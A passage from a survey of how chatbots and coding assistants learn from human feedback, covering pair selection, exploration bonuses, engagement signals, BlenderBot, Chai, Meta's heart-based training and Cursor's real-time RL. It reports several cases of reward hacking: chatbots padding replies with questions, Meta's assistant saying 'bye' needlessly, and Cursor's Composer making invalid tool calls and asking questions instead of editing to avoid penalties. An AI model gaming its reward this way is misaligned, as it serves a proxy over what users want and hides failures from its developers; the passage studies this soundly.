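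That is a saving of nearly half, but selecting the questions may have contributed little to it. Ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after 35,700 judgements, so the later ones made little difference on these tests. When Ji and colleagues skipped the confident pairs instead of training on the model's predictions for them, the average was about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 judgements. The small gain therefore seems to come from the predicted answers. It was also uneven, with better results on three tests, especially one of truthfulness, and worse results on the other three.

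Selection may help newer models less. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a version of Muldrew and colleagues' method on models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, and it rarely did better than choosing pairs at random. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest model beat its starting version 49% of the time after training on selected pairs and 55% after training on random ones. Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model from 9 seconds to 181. Selection kept one small model from losing its general abilities when the model was trained to be harmless. In another experiment, however, a model lost general abilities on average only when trained on selected pairs.

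Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh replies from a capable model already differ in useful ways, so a random pair is worth judging. The number of judgements may also matter. Oh and colleagues trained on sets of 10,000 examples, while the advantage Muldrew and colleagues found for selecting pairs on film reviews was already shrinking between 256 and 768 judgements. Selection could still be worthwhile for a chatbot that learns from one person, who will make only a few hundred choices. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, and Asghari and colleagues got better results from pairs on which their networks disagreed than from random ones.

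### Steering the policy instead

A program can also influence its questions by changing how the policy writes. DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses random prompts and gets a judgement on every pair. It adds a bonus to the DPO objective that encourages replies unlike those in past comparisons. The size of the bonus depends on this quantity:

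$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of 512 numbers, taken from the model's internal representation, that describes the difference between two replies. $V$ adds up the same lists for all past pairs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and every list, as a vector, has length 1. If 3 past pairs differed in the same way as the new one and the rest were unrelated, the square root would be 0.5. With 99 such pairs, it would be 0.1. The policy's incentive to keep trying a kind of reply therefore shrinks as the judge sees more replies of that kind.

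After three rounds of training with the same amount of feedback, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies, compared with 36.1 for plain online DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier exploration method. Its lead over plain online DPO on the other chat and knowledge tests was less than 2 points. The experiments didn't measure how many judgements DEPO would save.

Knowing which of two bad replies is worse does little to improve a chatbot, so some uncertainty isn't worth resolving. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing methods that favour uncertain replies can explore inefficiently for a related reason. It proposes targeting the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, though its proofs cover only a simplified setting without prompts.

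### What exploring costs the user

None of these experiments with language models asked people for new judgements, so they don't measure how exploring would affect those people. Settles compares an active learner's questions with the risks a program takes when it explores in reinforcement learning. In a live conversation, the user bears those risks because they want a good reply, whereas an annotator can label a strange document without needing anything from it.

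Experimenting does less harm when the user chooses from a list of candidates, so Ji and colleagues count regret only for the reply the user picks. Suppose each ordinary candidate has a 50% chance of being good and each experimental one has a 10% chance, all independently. A list of five ordinary candidates then contains a good reply 97% of the time. Replacing two of them with experimental replies lowers that only to 90%. If the chatbot sent a single reply, experimenting would lower the chance of a good one from 50% to 10%.

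The user still has to read the bad replies, and informative comparisons can take longer. In one example from Asghari and colleagues about a news article, the pair of replies expected to improve the reward model most was about four times as long as the pair expected to improve it least. Settles reports that the effort needed to label an example can vary a lot, and that methods that ignore this may do no better than random selection. Reducing the number of choices may therefore reduce the user's time by a smaller proportion.

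Published scores usually don't measure the quality of replies during training. Asghari and colleagues' policy drew each word at random from the five most probable when it wrote replies for comparison, but always took the most probable word when they measured its performance. Muldrew and colleagues also made their model's replies less random for testing. The scores therefore measure a model that has stopped exploring, or nearly so, while a user who helped to train it would have seen more random replies.

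Too much exploration can hurt the finished model as well as the people who train it. In the DEPO experiments, doubling the weight of the exploration bonus lowered the final model's win rate on general requests from 92.8% to 89.6%. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, are weaker evidence. They fell in the second round for every method and partly recovered in the third for all but one. The paper suggests that exploration can do harm in the short term, but the bonus probably didn't cause this drop, since plain DPO, which has none, fell the most.

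The telephone system asked its question at the end of each call, so asking didn't make any call worse. A chatbot could do something similar by sending one reply when it has good evidence about what the user wants and showing a list only when it doesn't. Users would have much less to read, but the chatbot could miss its own mistakes. The telephone system missed nearly half of the failures it didn't ask about.

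It also matters whether the person who receives an experimental reply benefits from it. Suppose the reply is 10 points worse than the usual one, and what the model learns from it makes each later reply 0.01 points better. The model then needs 1,000 later messages to make up the loss. A large service handles that many very quickly, but nearly all of them come from other people. A personal copy that receives ten messages a day would need 100 days, but the person who got the bad reply would also get the better ones.

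## What did earlier chatbots taught by people show?

The 2016 chatbot had a dedicated teacher who picked or wrote its replies turn after turn. Most people who talk to a chatbot do much less. They object, laugh, occasionally press a thumbs-up button, or carry on talking. Between 2016 and 2023, several research groups tried to train chatbots on these smaller signals.

### Learning from a teacher's words

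People usually correct a chatbot in words. "No, the answer is kitchen" contains more information than a reward of 0, but a policy gradient can only use a number. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) proposed forward prediction, a way to train on the words. The model learns to predict what the teacher will say about an answer, and in doing so learns which answers are right.

Weston used questions about very short stories, in which Mary goes to the kitchen and the teacher asks where Mary is. The model reads the story and the question and gives each possible answer $a$ a probability $p_a$. It then combines the answers like this:

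$$o = \sum_{a} p_a \left(y_a + \beta \, \mathbf{1}[a = a^*]\right)$$

Here $y_a$ is a list of numbers that represents the answer $a$, and $a^*$ is the answer the chatbot gave. The model also learns the list $\beta$, which marks that answer. The model predicts the teacher's response from $o$ and the question.

If the chatbot answered "kitchen" and $p_a$ for "kitchen" is 0.9, the mark enters the sum at 90% of its full strength. If $p_a$ is 0.05, it enters at 5%. The mark's strength helps predict praise or correction only if right answers have high probabilities and wrong ones have low ones. Training therefore pushes the probabilities that way, and the model can then use them to answer questions. Weston found that a model could learn to answer correctly this way without any rewards.

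In Weston's experiments, the teacher followed a script and a fixed rule determined how often the student's answers were right, so what the model learned never affected the next conversation. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues let the model answer the questions itself. Their scripted teacher praised every correct answer but rewarded only half of them, and gave the right answer after every mistake.

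They compared forward prediction with reward-based imitation, in which the model imitates its rewarded answers and ignores the rest. Reward-based imitation is much like the 2016 chatbot's update after a pick. In one experiment, each model answered a full set of questions, trained on the teacher's responses, and then answered a new set. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model got right after each round.

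| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 74 | 87 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Forward prediction | 99 | 96 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 29 |
| Forward prediction, balanced | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Both methods together | 99 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 |

Reward-based imitation improved because a better model answers correctly more often and so gets more rewards to learn from. In Weston's version, where the student never improved, the same method reached 59% when 1% of the student's answers were right and 81% when 10% were.

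Results from forward prediction swung widely because the method worked so well. By the third round, the model made so few mistakes that the teacher gave it little except praise. The model then learned to predict the same response to everything, and its answers got much worse. It recovered when the teacher began correcting its mistakes again. Li and colleagues fixed the swings by training equally on each kind of response. The same problem could affect any chatbot that learns from complaints, since people complain less as the chatbot improves.

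Li and colleagues also tried updating the model after smaller batches. Reward-based imitation could then get stuck on a few answers unless the model sometimes answered at random. With enough random answers, it did about as well as REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that also learns from unrewarded answers. Batch size made little difference to reward-based imitation or forward prediction. They therefore collected feedback from real people in one large batch, which is easier to organise.

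For that experiment, paid workers wrote questions about films. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 of these questions with known answers and had it answer 10,000 more. Workers then commented on its answers in their own words. One worker pointed out that the model had named a genre instead of a writer, and suggested two names.

The model trained on the first 1,000 questions got 33.3% of the test questions right. Rewarding every correct answer among the 10,000 raised this to 37.5%. Combining the 1,000 known answers with forward prediction on the comments gave 43.1% without further rewards and about 44% with them.

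Nearly all of the improvement came from the comments, probably because the model could learn from rewards only on questions it could already answer. A comment on a wrong answer could include the right one. For comparison, a model trained on 5,000 questions with known answers scored 42.9%, and one trained on 10,000 scored 47.6%. The 10,000 comments therefore helped about as much as 4,000 to 5,500 known answers.

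These conditions were easier than a real conversation because the workers saw the correct answer beside the chatbot's, whereas someone who asks who wrote a film usually doesn't know. The researchers also calculated the rewards from the known answers instead of getting them from the workers. Li and colleagues ran a second round, which raised accuracy from 47.8% to about 50%, but it used scripted comments. Their human experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from the way people really write, but it doesn't test live learning, because the model stayed fixed while the workers commented.

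### Asking for a correction

Small talk has no set of correct replies to check against, so a chatbot first needs a way to detect that it has said something wrong. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that picked its replies from about 128,000 lines people had written. A second model read each message from the user and estimated the probability that the user was satisfied. If the probability was below 50%, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead.

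In one conversation, a worker asked about the chatbot's last mistake, and it replied that it had a toothpick business. The worker objected and, when the chatbot asked for a correction, wrote that it should have "told me about a recent mistake". In a sample of corrections, only 53% could have been used word for word as replies. The rest were suggestions, lists of options, or instructions like this worker's. The researchers used all the corrections unedited by training the chatbot to predict them, as in forward prediction.

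When the user seemed satisfied, the user's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. Both these messages and users' corrections made the chatbot better at picking out the reply a person had really given from 20 possibilities. A chatbot trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people got 30.3% right, and adding 60,000 user messages and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. When the chatbot started with 131,000 examples, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. About 20,000 corrections helped as much as 60,000 ordinary messages, which makes sense because each correction addressed a mistake the chatbot seemed to have made.

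Hancock and colleagues also tried asking for a correction when the chatbot was unsure of its reply, which is closer to standard active learning. This worked badly. The best setting caught 99% of the mistakes, but only 39% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. The satisfaction model, trained on only 1,000 rated examples, caught 84% of the mistakes, and 84% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. A chatbot can be unsure because it has several good replies to choose from, so its uncertainty is much weaker evidence of a problem than a user's message such as "What are you talking about?"

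Excellent replies were far harder to spot than bad ones. Even with more than 34,000 training examples, no setting that found at least 10% of the excellent replies was right about more than 70% of the replies it flagged. People tend to object to bad replies in similar ways, but after a good one they just continue the conversation.

Training the chatbot on its own apparently successful replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%. The drop may overstate the harm, because the test counted only lines written by people as correct. Still, the result suggests that inferring approval from the next message is risky. The 2016 chatbot also learned from its own replies, but a person had deliberately picked them.

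The workers who chatted with the self-feeding chatbot were paid to keep going. After each correction, the chatbot asked them to choose a new topic. Unpaid users might have left, especially if the chatbot had misread their mood.

### When people rarely vote

A voting button interrupts less than a request for a correction, but people can ignore it. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots on a website with up and down arrows beside every reply. They asked people to use the arrows, but people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. The researchers therefore looked for signs of enjoyment in the conversations and combined them into a reward:

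$$R = 0.157\,q + 0.153\,h + 0.148\,w + 0.142\,s + 0.142\,c + 0.138\,m + 0.120\,n$$

The terms stand for:

- $q$, whether the chatbot asks a question
- $h$, how often "ha" appears in the user's response
- $w$, the number of words in that response
- $s$, how positive its tone is
- $c$, whether the user's tone improved during the conversation
- $m$, how close the chatbot's reply is in meaning to the user's message
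- $n$, a score for the length of the conversation

This formula again used hand-written criteria. Unlike the 2016 terms, most of its terms depend on what a person did, but developers still decided what counted as good and how much weight to give it. For example, the chatbot gets the same credit for laughter when someone types "haha, what?" at a nonsensical reply as when someone enjoys a joke.

Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots on a stored batch of 14,232 exchanges so that they could check each one before anyone talked to it. A chatbot trained with a standard reinforcement learning method quickly learned to exploit the reward formula. It asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the 30-word limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The reward for questions was easy to exploit because it didn't depend on anything the user did.

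The remedy was a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{c_0} - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, and the constant $c_0 = 2$ sets the balance between reward and penalty. The trained chatbots now wrote plausible English and became noticeably more cheerful. Workers rated each chatbot on five qualities, for a total between 5 and 35. The best average with the penalty was 14.67, compared with 11.91 for the best version of the standard method.

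However, the original model scored higher before reinforcement learning than the retrained models did after it. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, a 2020 follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues, lists the same ratings alongside the original model's 18.59. In the follow-up's main experiment, with about 45,000 exchanges, the original model scored 16.03 and the best retrained model scored 12.18.

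The penalty stopped the retrained chatbots from producing nonsense but not from reward hacking. They drew more laughter and positive feeling from users, as the reward was designed to encourage, but people rated them lower, most of all for variety. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of pleasant remarks.

In the follow-up, the researchers used the few votes to choose among 30 possible signals, keeping those that were higher for replies with upvotes than for replies with downvotes. Conversation length failed this test, so they dropped it. They set the weights by hand after trying three combinations. A small number of deliberate judgements can therefore help check a formula even when there are too few to train on.

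Both papers conclude that signals such as the user's tone are a better basis for training than votes, but the evidence is mixed. In 2019, a chatbot trained only on the user's tone averaged 15.40 and one trained only on votes averaged 13.00. In 2020, the averages were 14.40 and 14.53. Each 2020 average has a margin of error of about 2 points, so that experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

### Learning from the public

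In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of rare votes by giving people a reason to write well. They built a free fantasy game in which a player and a chatbot acted out characters such as thieves. The game awarded stars for good acting, and the chatbot learned by imitating the players' lines.

More than 13,000 people played the game. The first models had learned only from paid workers. The second models also trained on about 51,000 examples from players, and the third on another 180,000. Accuracy at finding the right reply rose each time, even on conversations between paid workers. A player's line cost a fifth as much as a paid worker's because the researchers paid only for advertising. Training on players' lines also did more to keep later players in the game than training on paid workers' lines.

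Imitating users worked because the chatbot and the user had the same role. For example, a chatbot that plays a thief can learn from a person who plays one. But an assistant that imitated its users would learn to ask for help instead of giving it.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. The researchers released data from more than 353,000 conversations, with about 155,000 reactions from users. These users were less cooperative, and roughly a quarter of the conversations the researchers analysed were hostile or toxic. In those they analysed, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 4.5% of the chatbot's replies.

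Paid workers judged some of the same replies to test how informative the users' thumbs were. They rated as good 90% of the replies with a thumbs-up, 82.5% of those with no reaction, and only 38% of those that users had marked as off-topic. A thumbs-up therefore added little information, much less than a complaint did. Hancock and colleagues had seen a similar difference in people's messages.

Xu and colleagues then compared several ways of using this feedback on a version of the chatbot with 3 billion weights. They trained the model to imitate good replies. For bad replies, they used the Cringe loss, which trains the model to replace each word with another to which it already gives a high probability. Some versions learned directly from the thumbs ratings, and others used a reward model to label all the stored replies as good or bad.

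| Training | Replies the reward model rates good | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Imitating users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| Users' thumbs, directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Reward model trained on thumbs, paid judgements and safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

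The first column of scores is biased towards the last two rows, because the same reward model labelled their training data and scored the results. The second column is a fairer check, and the reward models also did better there than using the thumbs ratings directly.

This comparison used feedback from real people, unlike the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, where a simulator made the choices. But it is weak evidence about live choices. About one reply in twenty had a thumbs rating, so the reward model may have helped mainly by labeling the rest. If a person picked a reply at every turn, the reward model would have far fewer left to label.

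The full-sized chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, went through three rounds of this training. Paid workers judged 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies good, then 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. Members of the public still reacted to few replies, but their reactions also improved. Thumbs-up rose from 2.12% of replies for the original to 3.47% for BlenderBot 3x, and thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%.

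In the later rounds, Xu and colleagues used the reward model to evaluate the chatbot's new replies to conversations they had already collected, so they didn't need new reactions from users. Even with 155,000 reactions available, the reward model missed some obvious faults, so for the second round they added a few hand-written rules against repeated phrases and poor punctuation.

### What keeps people writing

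The public conversations also contained millions of reactions that users had not intended as feedback. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, took 3.1 million BlenderBot replies and recorded whether the user wrote back, whether that message was long, and whether it sounded joyful. They trained a separate classifier to predict each signal from the conversation and the chatbot's reply.

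A 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies to each message, and the classifier selected the one it predicted would do best. Because the chatbot's weights didn't change, the experiment shows which replies a signal favours without the complications of training the chatbot on it.

The researchers had hoped to predict how long a conversation would last. Their classifiers were less than 60% accurate on a test where guessing would give 50%, so they settled for predicting the next message. A single reply apparently has little predictable effect on when a conversation ends.

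Paid workers compared the selected replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked both for various kinds of behaviour. The table gives the results as percentages, with ties making up the rest of the workers' verdicts.

| Selected for | Workers prefer it | Workers prefer the original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | – | 17 | 9 | 32.5 |
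| User writes back | 32 | 33 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| User writes 20 words or more | 43 | 31 | 17 | 12.5 | 46 |
| User writes 5 words or more, with joy | 36.5 | 27 | 8.5 | 6 | 49 |

Replies selected to keep the user writing were more controversial and less friendly, and workers liked them no better than the original replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected replies provoked people into answering. Annoyed users write back as well as delighted ones, so this signal favors replies that cause either reaction. Using the user's joy as the signal separates the two reactions, and it halved the share of controversial replies.

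The percentages seem to come from about 200 replies per signal. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies could be due to chance, and the rise in controversial ones is borderline. The fall in controversial replies with the joy signal is probably too large to be due to chance.

All three signals also favoured requests for information, much as the earlier reward formulas had favoured questions. Some of the increase in requests came from the selection process, because simply choosing the most probable of the 20 replies raised their share to 43%. But with the joy signal, off-topic requests for information rose from 3% to 8% of replies, perhaps because a slightly irrelevant question also keeps people engaged.

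Each signal favors some qualities over others. Workers preferred the replies selected for long messages from users by the widest margin, although these were less friendly than the originals. Selecting for joy avoids quarrels, but Pang and colleagues note that it may also steer the chatbot away from serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Even if users supply all the data, someone has to decide which qualities matter more.

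### Many people, but no continuous updates

The table compares the studies by who gave the feedback and when it changed the chatbot.

| Chatbot | People | What it learned from | When people's feedback changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film questions, 2016 | Paid workers | Comments on answers | After one batch |
| Self-feeding chatbot, 2019 | Paid workers | Corrections and ordinary messages | After one or two batches |
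| Website chatbots, 2019–2020 | People using the website | A formula based mostly on their reactions | After one batch in each study |
| Fantasy game, 2020 | Players | The players' own lines | After each of two batches |
| BlenderBot 3x, 2023 | The public and paid workers | A reward model's labels | After one collection, reused for three rounds |
| Reply selection, 2023 | The public | Predictions of the user's next message | Never (it changed only which reply was sent) |

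Together, these studies showed that people's ordinary reactions contain enough information to improve a chatbot, that complaints are easier to interpret than approval, and that the choice of signal can matter more than the amount of data. Millions of returned messages gave Pang and colleagues no improvement that workers could see, while 10,000 written comments clearly helped the film chatbot.

None of these studies updated a chatbot continuously from many real users, though the field's language can obscure this. The title of the 2022 paper that introduced Meta's public chatbot, *BlenderBot 3*, calls it an agent that "continually learns", but according to a footnote, training happens in successive large batches and "the model is not updated online". The fantasy game came closest because players talked to newer models in each round, but those models learned from what players wrote, not from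 players' judgements of the replies.

Li and colleagues updated a model after small batches, using a scripted teacher, and found that the timing hardly mattered. A script applies the same standard every time, but people get bored and disagree with one another, so the result may not carry over to a crowd.

Hancock and colleagues provide the only direct evidence from people on the value of fresh feedback. They compared two chatbots that each learned from 40,000 corrections. They retrained one halfway through collecting its corrections, so the second half addressed the newer version's mistakes. Its accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 36.7% for the other, a small but statistically clear difference. Retraining halfway made no difference to the value of users' ordinary messages. They thought more frequent or online updates might help further, but left this for future work.

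A proper test would randomly assign users to two copies of a chatbot, one that updates after every reaction and one that updates weekly. It would also have to account for users affecting each other's conversations, which can't happen with a single teacher. On the continuously updated copy, one user's joke could change the answer the next user gets within minutes.

Members of the public also never chose between candidate replies in these studies. Users left about 95% of BlenderBot's replies unrated, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were optional and didn't change the conversation in progress. Choosing a reply does affect what happens next, so people might choose more often than those users rated. They might also tire of reading five replies to every message, and the experiments don't show which would happen.

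## Do deployed assistants learn from live user reactions?

Several deployed assistants learn from user reactions, but usually from stored reactions and through a reward model. A company with millions of users can build a large dataset even from a reaction that very few of them give, which most earlier research groups couldn't do. The best-documented cases are a companion app, Meta's assistant and a code editor. Of these, only the code editor's developers describe updating a model within hours of users' reactions.

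### Choosing replies that bring people back

On the Chai app, people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model on the behaviour of the app's users. A chatbot with 6 billion weights then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same, as in Pang and colleagues' experiment with BlenderBot.

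The researchers tried three versions of the reward model. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a new one, and the third whether the user would do both. They tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

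| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. Requests for a new reply help to identify people who keep typing only because they haven't had a sensible answer. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined version's lead over the middle one could be due to chance. In other tests, Irvine and colleagues lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but that was not how they got the 30% gain in retention.

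The app also requested star ratings for about 5% of replies, and about 84% of those ratings were the maximum, four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. As with BlenderBot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, negative feedback was more informative than positive feedback.

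### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

They picked hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were a better sign that people would return. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who like an assistant probably both give it hearts and come back.

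The reward model learned from a million replies, 100,000 of them with a heart. A random million would have included only about 1,000 with hearts, too few to learn much from. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Giving a heart is a deliberate judgement, although Han and colleagues call it implicit feedback. They inferred only the negative labels, by counting every reply without a heart as a negative example, though most of those users had presumably just not bothered to react.

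Before training on the reward model's scores, Han and colleagues checked them against ten versions of the assistant that Meta had already tried on the public. Each version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore predict fairly well, before anyone used a new version, whether it would get more hearts. However, nobody had trained those ten versions to win hearts, so the check didn't test whether a policy trained to do so would exploit the reward model.

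Training resembled the 2016 chatbot's loop, with the reward model in place of the user. The policy wrote four replies to a prompt, the reward model selected one, and the policy learned from it. Over about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each, the reward model made more than a million selections without human input. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, did the same for helpfulness and safety on their own sets of prompts. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and varied only the weight on hearts.

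They then randomly assigned users to three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results for hearts with the researchers' other measurements.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies to prompts designed to provoke them | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
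| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the larger one. The smaller gain is uncertain because its error range is about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the researchers assigned whole users to each version. A few people who give hearts to everything could shift the result more than the calculation accounts for. The 28% gain, with a range of 19% to 37%, is probably real.

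Han and colleagues report the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because adding the same number to every Bradley–Terry score changes them without changing any prediction. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula directly, the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means that the original version's reply would beat the new version's about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but less alarming than "16%" sounds.

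The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so we shouldn't expect training on heart reactions to make an assistant more truthful.

The trained versions also started to say goodbye for no reason. When one user greeted the assistant, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the larger weight sometimes said "Bye!" turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, although saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant.

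Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Earlier signals, such as a long message from the user, had favoured more questions.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for hearts only when it also scores well for helpfulness. That could help because they applied their reward models to separate prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently didn't score needless goodbyes on the prompts used for hearts.

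### A new model every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has gone further towards live training. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trained the model on accepted and rejected suggestions, using a policy gradient and no reward model.

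They illustrate the reward with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

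Policy gradients need on-policy data, meaning feedback on what the current policy does, so Cursor released updated versions of Tab throughout the day. Releasing each version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number accepted stayed about the same.

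In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar system for Composer, Cursor's agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' behaviour into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Engineers then test the new version, partly on tasks from their own past coding sessions, and release it if they find no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

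In a live comparison, training on user behaviour increased the edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are. The shorter wait may also explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages, since an extra second of delay on Chai shortened conversations by 3%.

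The table sets these systems side by side.

| System | When feedback changes the weights | What users do | What turns it into an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | Never (it only changes which reply the app sends) | Carry on, or ask for a new reply | A reward model, used for selection |
| Meta's assistant | After a batch | Give a heart, or don't | A reward model |
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Accept or reject a suggestion | Points set by engineers |
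| Composer | About every 5 hours | Keep the edits, or complain | A reward formula written by engineers |

Tab is the closest of the four to the 2016 chatbot. A person accepts or rejects the model's output, and that decision directly updates the model a short time later. But the person sees one suggestion instead of five, and the output is code rather than conversation. Pressing Tab is also less of a judgement than picking a reply, since the programmer presses it to get the code.

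Composer is trained on user reactions almost live, but its developers still write the rewards. They decide how much it counts when a user keeps an edit, compared with a complaint or a delay. Jaques and colleagues had earlier hand-written a reward based on users' laughter.

Live feedback is also only a small part of how Cursor trains these models. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, with extra rewards that engineers designed for coding style, communication and sensible tool use. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. Jackson and colleagues present real-time training as a way to fix what simulation gets wrong, above all the behaviour of users, who are much harder to simulate than computers.

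### Do real users expose cheating?

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Engineers had originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Training on the remaining examples probably lowered the probability of failed valid attempts, which raised the probability of invalid calls. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

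In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking a question carried no penalty. The incentive is easier to see in Tab's simpler rule, where an edit with a 15% chance of acceptance would have an expected reward of −0.10 and doing nothing would earn 0. Tab's developers want it to suggest nothing in that case, because unwanted suggestions distract people, but someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed. The engineers changed the reward after noticing that Composer was editing less and less.

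Jackson and colleagues accept that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that a model is less likely to get away with it. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, they write, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

The argument explicitly assumes that the reward captures what users want, but in both examples it didn't. Users presumably disliked broken tool calls, but the engineers had thrown away the examples that would have shown this. Engineers caught the problem with clarifying questions because they were tracking how often the model edited code. They can also monitor training this way in simulation. During Composer 2's simulated training, engineers noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and they added rewards to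 correct such habits.

Meta's result is harder to reconcile with the argument. Real users gave the version that said "bye" too often 28% more hearts than the original. The reward model had predicted a rise of about 33%, which was fairly close. If Meta had chosen a version by hearts alone, it would have released the one with the worst reward hacking. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting how often "bye" appeared.

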